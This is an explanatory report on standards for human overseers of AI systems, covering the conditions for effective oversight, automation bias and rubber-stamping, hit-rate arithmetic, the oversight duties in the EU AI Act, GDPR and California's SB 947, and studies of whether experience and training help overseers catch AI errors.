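# Standards for human overseers of AI systems: expertise, motivation and personal risk

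## What overseers do and what an override takes

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system or review its output, with the power to intervene. Hospitals, police forces and social media companies use human oversight, and many laws and policies rely on it as a safeguard where a system's mistakes can hurt people. An override is a decision that goes against the system's output, or an act that stops or reverses it.

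A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in his hospital's emergency department when its AI system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart examined the patient, an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not handle a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. He explained this, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Hart refused, and that a physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) also reports that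 a physician stepped in, but says the patient was given fluids slowly. Both articles appear to rely on Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

The alert may have been right, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to it. An overseer in his position has to judge the output together with the action the workplace is about to take in response.

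*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into four steps: monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. Hart took all four steps at one bedside. In the paper's example, they are spread across a hospital that uses an AI tool to find bleeding in head scans. A radiologist spots a wrong output, judges it dangerous to the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer tracks the tool's mistakes over many scans, and a committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients.

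### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Overseers work at different stages. Some approve each output before it takes effect ("in the loop"). Some watch a running system and step in when it goes wrong ("on the loop"). Others examine decisions afterwards, often because someone has contested one. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists all three in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the report of a 2025 seminar.

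What overseers can achieve depends a good deal on when they step in. Those who approve decisions beforehand see one case at a time and, in theory, have a chance to think about it. Monitoring a system as it runs is harder to do well. In the seminar's example of driverless cars, a remote operator looks after a whole fleet without watching any car continuously. When a car in difficulty sends a request, the operator has to drop other work and work out remotely what is happening, while the car still handles the most urgent decisions. Those who review decisions afterwards have more time and evidence, but the harm may already have happened. They can, however, see patterns that no single case reveals, such as a hiring tool ranking women slightly lower across thousands of applications.

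People also move between these roles. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, yet experienced users also let more actions through automatically. With experience, users shift from approving every step to monitoring the agent.

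Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, classifies overseers differently, by whether they can influence the initial decision. First-degree overseers can, as when doctors and judges weigh an AI prediction before deciding. Second-degree overseers can only correct a decision that has already been made, through reviews, audits and appeals. At Meta, software removes many of the posts that break the company's rules and passes a smaller number to human moderators, who are first-degree overseers because they decide whether a post stays up. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Facebook and Instagram, is second-degree. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

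Some people who monitor AI systems are first-degree overseers in Laux's sense, and others are not. A remote operator who picks the route for a stuck car shapes the decision, while someone who shuts down a payment system after it has wrongly rejected 200 customers limits the damage. Developers are also hard to classify. The person who chose the fraud score above which a bank's software cancels a card payment affects every later decision but never sees a customer. Laux would decide case by case whether to count developers as first-degree overseers.

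One person can hold more than one oversight role. Gaube and colleagues point out that a radiologist can use an AI tool, override a particular result, and report a pattern of errors to the people who maintain the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two usual choices of overseer: experts in the subject, who can tell whether an output is right, and people trained specifically to spot AI failures.

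### The four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they can carry that action out, they know about both the risk and the action, and they want to avert the risk. From this, Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions, and they call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

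*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking. Overseers without causal power sometimes have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or input that their workplace ignores by default. Something similar happened in 2020, when the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

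*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge can be incomplete, as long as the overseer can recognise the risk and pick an action that reduces it. A nurse who had Hart's authority, alertness and concern for the patient, but did not know what a dialysis catheter implies about fluids, would have followed the protocol and unknowingly done harm.

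*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through on it. Lack of sleep, intoxication or the work itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. That overseer has a working stop control, knows how to use it and wants to prevent a crash, but still fails to use it in time. On their account, a person acting on reflex can still have self-control, so a worker who hits the stop button in a split second is still effective. The boundaries of this condition are a little blurry, as Langer and Sterz listed only three conditions when they presented the theory at the 2025 seminar, one of them "control and power", while the seminar's working group on definitions kept all four.

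*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks fitting intentions, despite knowing exactly what they are doing and having full power to do it. An overseer can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as conflicting duties. A human resources manager may have to keep a hiring tool fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

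Sterz and colleagues compress the theory into a slogan: "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." The reasoning is short. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for something if they could causally affect it, knew enough about it, and were in control of what they did. Those are the first three conditions. So an overseer who meets them is responsible for how the risk is handled, and becomes effective once they also want to handle it properly. The racist reviewer is fully responsible and ineffective. An overseer whose stop button is dead is ineffective too, but bears no moral responsibility for failing to stop the machine, and an employer who blames them for it is blaming the wrong person. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a theory of legal responsibility, which differs between countries and areas of law.)

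The "if and only if" is a weaker commitment than it seems, because the definitions depend on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say that the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory floor and an admissions office need different things, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, instead assess effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. The two approaches are compatible if measured harm is used to find out whether overseers are failing and the four conditions are then used to find out why.

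Fear is harder to classify. An overseer may see an error and have the authority to override the system, but hold back because of what might happen to them if the system turns out to have been right. The EDPS treats this as a lack of perceived agency, which is close to causal power. Sterz and colleagues seem to treat it more as a matter of intentions. They suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they think they could not explain their decision well. Fear seems to fit better under intentions, because the overseer has the power to override and chooses not to use it.

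### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a computational pathology study, describes a strict way to measure the acceptance of wrong advice, which is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly, then switched after seeing a wrong output. This separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes. Experience gives limited protection. In a 2023 experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and both novices and veterans were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

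Overseers can become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Sterz and colleagues consider it rational for overseers to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is almost always right. However, an overseer who does so may miss the rare error.

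Overseers also err by rejecting good outputs. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces it to causes including overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after past errors. But some distrust is reasonable when outputs are often wrong. A nurse at Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false.

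Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without a review that could have changed the result. Automation bias is one cause, but a sceptical overseer with ten seconds per case will rubber-stamp as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task where one request had been secretly swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests with an automated check, and testers may care less about a test environment than about their own files, but these factors are unlikely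 to account for such a low rejection rate. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are capable of refusing a request when it seems worth reading.

### From noticing to stopping

For an override to work, the overseer has to notice that the output is wrong, act on it, and have the action take effect in time. Suppose an overseer notices 80% of wrong outputs, acts on 70% of those noticed, and the action takes effect in 90% of those cases. The share of wrong outputs stopped, known as the hit rate, is then:

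0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 wrong outputs. The overseer misses 200, notices 240 but lets them pass, and tries to correct the other 560 but fails on 56. About half the errors get through, even though none of these failure rates looks alarming alone.

An overseer's expertise mainly affects whether they notice an error. Whether they act on it depends on their motivation and what they personally risk by objecting. Whether the action takes effect depends on their authority and time. Self-control affects both noticing and acting, since a tired overseer may overlook an error or fail to follow through. A problem at one step can also affect another. Time pressure, for example, can make errors harder to notice, although *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether it makes people rely more or less on automation.

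Oversight was weak at a different point in each of the cases above. Anthropic's testers could reject a command on the spot, so most of their failures probably came from not noticing a problem. Objections from Ofqual's advisers had little chance of taking effect. Hart noticed and acted, but changing the treatment required a physician, and one happened to be within earshot.

The arithmetic also shows where an employer's effort would go furthest. With the other figures fixed, training that made the overseer notice every error would raise the hit rate from 50% to 63%. Getting the overseer to act on every error they already notice would raise it to 72%. (An overseer who rejected every output would stop 90% of the wrong ones, at the cost of throwing out most of the correct ones too.)

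Even the 63% is probably optimistic, because people are more willing to act on errors they are sure about. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, and the overseer notices all of these and acts on 88% of them. The other half are subtle, and the overseer notices 60% of these and acts on 40% of those noticed. Overall, the overseer still notices 80% of errors and acts on 70% of those noticed. If training enables the overseer to notice every subtle error but they still act on only 40% of the subtle errors they notice, the hit rate rises to about 58%, because the overseer does not feel sure enough to challenge many of the newly noticed errors.

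## The minimum that current law requires

Most of the rules that will require employers to appoint overseers have yet to take effect. The EU's AI Act will require overseers for many systems from December 2027, and California's SB 947 will require a human check on some decisions to discipline or fire people from July 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy regulations instead put extra duties on organisations that let software make important decisions alone. An organisation avoids those duties if a person is properly involved, which gives employers a reason to present a cursory look as a review. Much of the legal argument is about how to distinguish the two.

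### The AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must already check before sale (Annex I).

The provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it. Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, lists what the assigned person must be able to do:

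- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

These duties fall on the provider and apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider that supplies a clear display, an accurate manual and a working stop control has probably met them, even if the deployer then assigns an untrained temporary worker to oversee the system.

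The list covers two of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. It addresses self-control only through the item on automation bias, and it leaves out fitting intentions. The automation bias item is also weak as worded, since an overseer can be aware that people over-rely on machines and still approve the next 200 outputs without reading them.

Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. One of its recitals (non-binding explanatory passages) adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, but the Act does not prescribe a qualification, a number of training hours or a test.

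Authority is the requirement that would have mattered most to Adam Hart, whose hospital's protocol turned the sepsis alert into an order for fluids. A European hospital that made someone like Hart the overseer of such a system would presumably also have to let him depart from the protocol. But it could avoid this by giving the role to a safety officer in another building, because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and the Act's requirements on competence and authority cover only the people they assign.

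Article 26 also gives deployers duties that may fall to overseers. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, counts this suspension among the deployer's oversight tasks. In a large organisation, the person who notices the problem will rarely be able to switch off the system, so the deployer needs a quick way for that person to reach someone who can. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

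### Two people for a face match

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital allows the system's operator to be one of them. The logs must identify the people who verified each match, which the Act expressly requires for no other kind of oversight.

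How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them rejects half of all false matches. If their errors are unrelated, a false match gets past both a quarter of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

But some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the false matches are easy, so that each person rejects 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each rejects only 10%. Each person still rejects 50% overall, but the share that gets past both is now:

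0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

The second check then cuts the share of false matches that get through only from 50% to 41%, even though it doubles the staff. The benefit is probably smaller still if the second person can see that the first has already confirmed the match. The Act requires the two to verify the match "separately" but does not specify whether the second may know the first one's answer, so a cautious deployer would hide it.

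EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained. When police use such a system after the event to search for a suspect, Article 26(10) still bars them from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the output alone.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

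The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in use by those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The AI Act would therefore allow a company to keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without assigning anyone to oversee it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

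The Omnibus also moved machinery, including many factory robots, to a separate set of rules. The European Commission has to add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements have to reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, so makers will have to build robots that a person can stop. Article 26 is not among the articles they must reflect, so any duty to employ a competent person with the authority to stop the robot may have to come from ordinary workplace safety law.

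AI literacy is the one relevant duty in the Act that already applies. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "support the development of AI literacy" and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Legislators cited the burden on smaller firms as a reason, and argued that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not the law requires it.

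A firm can now satisfy Article 4 by offering suitable training to the people who oversee its hiring software, without checking whether they learned anything. Article 26(2) will not require those people to be competent until December 2027. The Omnibus did not weaken that requirement, and it added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, which may eventually clarify what "necessary competence" means.

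### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand that a human intervene.

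Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely", which the EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted in joint guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, a human reviewer counts only if the review is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer-generated profile without any real influence on the result does not count. The authorities also told organisations to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

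Courts have examined whether human involvement is more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human checks on drivers it had deactivated for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the lender made the decision. Article 22 therefore still applies to the score when a loan officer nearly always follows it.

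A low override rate does not by itself prove that a review is token, just as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code did not prove rubber-stamping. A reviewer who rejects 1% of outputs is doing an excellent job if those are the system's only errors, but is missing most errors if 10% of outputs are wrong. The 2018 tests avoid this problem because they are based on the reviewer's position and method of work, but they do not directly measure results.

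The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) goes further in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which also discussed Ofqual's advisers. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A competent reviewer who read every file carefully without improving the decisions would pass the 2018 tests but not meet this definition. The EDPS also lists as a common mistake the belief that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system. It recommends giving reviewers enough time, which the 2018 tests at most imply. But the EDPS states that the briefing does not interpret the law, so it is better evidence of good practice than of what Article 22 requires.

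### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or fire employees. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, the law does not require a review. The law does not define "primarily", so employers have an incentive to describe the software as one factor among several.

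Corroboration means checking the decision against the data behind the output or against other relevant information. The statute says that this supporting information "may include" managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, so one of these would apparently be enough. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, an article for employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), implies a stricter requirement, that the reviewer has to go through all of them.

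An employer may even corroborate an output using only the data that produced it. Whether this catches mistakes depends on what the data are. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video would see what had happened, but one who only compared the driver's score with the list of recorded violations would find that they matched and corroborate the mistaken penalty.

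Under SB 947, an employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This is stronger than anything in Article 26 of the AI Act, which calls for "authority" but attaches no consequence to a particular objection. The employer can still fire the person on other grounds. SB 947 also does not require the reviewer to have any training, knowledge of the system or independence, so a manager who already wants an employee gone could act as the reviewer.

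Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that in June 2026 the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and covered independent contractors and "deactivation" (cutting a gig worker off from an app). The summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed a clause letting workers sue for damages. That leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek a penalty of $500 per violation, injunctions and punitive damages.

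An employer that relied primarily on an automated system for a decision must give the affected employee a written notice that says so, confirms that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and names a contact for questions. The employee can also request a description of their own data that the system used. The contact does not have to be the reviewer, and the employer does not have to explain how the reviewer reached a conclusion.

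Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", SB 947 also requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. The quoted phrase omits "termination", and "deactivation" looks like a leftover from the earlier version. An employer might argue that it does not have to prove this when it has fired someone, but the rest of the bill's sentence refers to termination decisions, which suggests that legislators meant to include them.

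The ban on retaliation covers employees who use their rights under SB 947, allege a violation or help with enforcement. It does not expressly cover a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output. A reviewer who complained to the Labor Commissioner about pressure to approve an output would have a stronger claim to protection.

### The privacy regulations' definition

SB 947 leaves in place the California Privacy Protection Agency's separate regulations on automated decision-making. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

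Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These requirements are close to the European authorities' 2018 tests but are more specific about what the reviewer must know. If the reviewer meets all of them, the rules on automated decisions do not apply, including the duties to notify people and explain how the system reached its result.

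A review can meet one of the two Californian definitions but not the other. Suppose software gives a warehouse worker a productivity score of 31 and recommends dismissal. The HR officer does not know how the software calculates the score, but finds two poor evaluations in the worker's file and approves the dismissal. This may well count as corroboration under SB 947, but it would not count as human involvement under the privacy regulations because the officer cannot interpret the output. A business covered by both would do best to train its reviewers to meet the privacy regulations' definition and have them record the corroborating evidence that SB 947 requires.

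### Technical standards

Standards could define terms like "necessary competence" precisely enough for an auditor to check. Under the AI Act, once the EU has listed an official European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. It is Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the European draft prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. According to DIN, it contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is therefore likely to help providers with Article 14 more than it helps a hospital or employer decide who is competent under Article 26(2).

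Deployers may get more from an international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), which is meant for organisations of all types. The public comment period in Germany ended on 16 February 2026. The draft extends an earlier specification on controllability (ISO/IEC, 2024), which covers matters such as how a system hands over control and what resources that takes. Because the draft is guidance, it will not set requirements that an auditor could hold an organisation to. ISO has also registered a project on how organisations should set up teams of humans and machines. That project is meant to produce requirements for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, but it is at an early stage.

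### Time, motivation and proof

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. The GDPR guidelines come closest, because they expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which nobody can do in ten seconds. A regulator might also read "necessary support" in Article 26(2) as including time. Until one does, an employer can give a trained person with full authority 300 cases a day and argue that this satisfies the Act's wording.

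The rules discussed here also do not require employers to motivate overseers to object, or to protect them if they do. Legislators can hardly make overseers care about strangers, but they can remove some of the things that discourage objections. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers work arranged through apps, does this by protecting overseers from dismissal for doing their job.

Proving compliance is a more technical problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is harder to check whether a person stays alert to their own over-reliance, since that may depend on the person, the workload and the time of day. The paper also notes that four countries outside Europe (Argentina,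 Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda) have comparable rules in force, though these spell out less about what the human must do, so the difficulty extends beyond the EU.

The AI Act requires providers to document their oversight measures, and SB 947 can require employers to show that a review took place. Neither sets a standard for overseers' hit rate or false-override rate. A deployer could keep complete records under every rule in the table and still not know whether its overseers catch errors. In the table, "None" means that a rule has no express requirement.

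| Rule | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Motivation | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Employer supports AI literacy; no guaranteed level | None | None | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | System must let the overseer understand it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | System must let the overseer override or stop it | None | None | None |
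| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people with necessary competence and training | No action until both confirm the match | None | None | Logs identify who verified, not how well |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority | None, unless "support" includes it | None | None |
| GDPR, Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision; considers all relevant data | Authority to change the decision | None | None | Impact assessment records the degree of involvement, not its results |
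| SB 947 | None | Employer may not use an output the reviewer finds wrong or misleading | None | None | In some disputes, employer must show that the review took place |
| California privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output; analyses other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision | None | None | None |

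## Setting and testing the expertise required

The AI Act does not define "necessary competence", so employers for now have to work out what their overseers must know. Overseers need three kinds of knowledge, and few professions teach all three.

*Knowledge of the field* is what a competent doctor, recruiter or driver knows. Adam Hart used it to understand what his patient's dialysis catheter meant. *Knowledge of the system* covers what the AI system takes into account, how often it is wrong and in which situations. *Knowledge of interventions* covers what the overseer can do, how quickly it works and what happens afterwards. Refusing the fluids would have left Hart's patient with dangerously low blood pressure, so whoever refused them also had to know of another treatment and who could order it.

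People do not necessarily learn a system's limits by using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff who see alerts one patient at a time cannot work out such figures, so the employer or the provider has to supply them. A nurse who knew them would examine the patient before acting on an alert, and would keep watching for sepsis even without one.

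How much an overseer must know also depends on what the employer wants from them. Gaube and colleagues list three aims, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. Someone who only takes over must be able to do the work unaided. Catching errors also requires recognising a wrong output while the system seems to be working normally. For the two together to outperform either alone, the overseer must also leave the system's correct outputs unchanged.

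### Working back from the errors

An employer can set the requirements by listing the errors that the system can be expected to make, using the provider's documentation, test results and past incidents. For each error, the employer asks what sign of it would be visible, who would see that sign, what they would need to know to interpret it, and what they could do about the error. The table gives illustrative entries for a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, like the one in Gaube and colleagues' example.

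| Foreseeable error | Field | System | Interventions | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misses a small bleed | Reading a head scan unaided | Which bleeds the tool tends to miss | Correcting the report and alerting the treating doctor | Radiologist |
| Tool marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed | Telling the two apart | Common causes of false alarms | Cancelling the flag and any treatment it has set off | Radiologist |
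| Accuracy falls after the hospital replaces a scanner | Basic | The tool's usual flag rate and how scanners affect it | Suspending the tool and warning its users | Clinical safety officer |
| Tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients | Enough to rule out a medical explanation | Comparing error rates between groups | Restricting use and arranging a substitute | Safety officer and committee |
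| Tool goes offline | Reading the full workload unaided | Telling an outage from a run of clear scans | The fallback procedure | Radiologists on shift |

Each person needs enough expertise to catch the hardest error the employer assigns to them. Here, the radiologists do not need statistics, and the safety officer does not need to be able to find a small bleed. Sometimes the exercise shows that nobody in the current arrangement could catch an error. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using their past health spending as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse checking individual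 selections would have seen patients who did need help, so finding the error required someone to compare groups and know to ask what the algorithm had learned to predict.

An employer can also put a number on the level required, by running the earlier hit-rate calculation in reverse. Suppose the tool misses 10 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, and the hospital decides that it can tolerate 4 of these going uncorrected. The radiologists then have to stop 60% of the misses. If they act on 80% of the misses they notice, and the correction arrives in time in 95% of those cases, the share they need to notice is:

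0.60 / (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.79

The hospital could test its radiologists on scans where the tool is known to have missed a bleed, and require them to find about 79% of the missed bleeds. The test should also include scans that the tool got right, since a radiologist could catch every error by rejecting all of the tool's results. How many missed bleeds to tolerate is a moral and medical judgement that can't be calculated. But a pass mark like this has some connection to patients' safety, whereas a requirement of "five years' experience" has none until someone shows that experienced people catch more errors.

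### Whether experience protects

They probably do, though by how much varies a lot. The best-known study is still the 2023 mammography experiment that the EDPS cites, by Dratsch and colleagues. Its 27 radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

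| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the groups performed almost equally well, so an employer who looked only at everyday accuracy would have seen no reason to pay for experience. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the novices but still got most cases wrong. The experiment probably overstates how far the suggestions misled people. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the loss of a helpful hint. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions' error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than in real systems. The high rate may not have exaggerated the effect, though, because people tend to check less when a system is nearly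 always right.

A later experiment with a cleaner comparison gives a more favourable picture of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each checked 20 brain scans for bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable when working alone but only 23% with the AI. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. This is weak evidence that experts are immune to being misled by AI, because each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition.

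Experts may also be better at rejecting a false alarm than at noticing what the system has missed. In an eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers can inspect and dismiss a spot that the AI wrongly flags, but they get no prompt to check where it has missed a cancer. The study was small and used an unusually large number of AI errors, but its results give employers a reason to test separately how well overseers catch misses and reject false alarms.

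### Whether training protects

Many employers will try to meet their duties by sending overseers on an AI course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half to see ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations on six written cases, and half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors had 75 minutes, could use their usual reference sources and were free to ignore the model.

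Doctors who saw only the normal recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who saw some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the faulty advice did not lower reasoning scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, it lowered them by about 28 points, after adjustment, on the other three.

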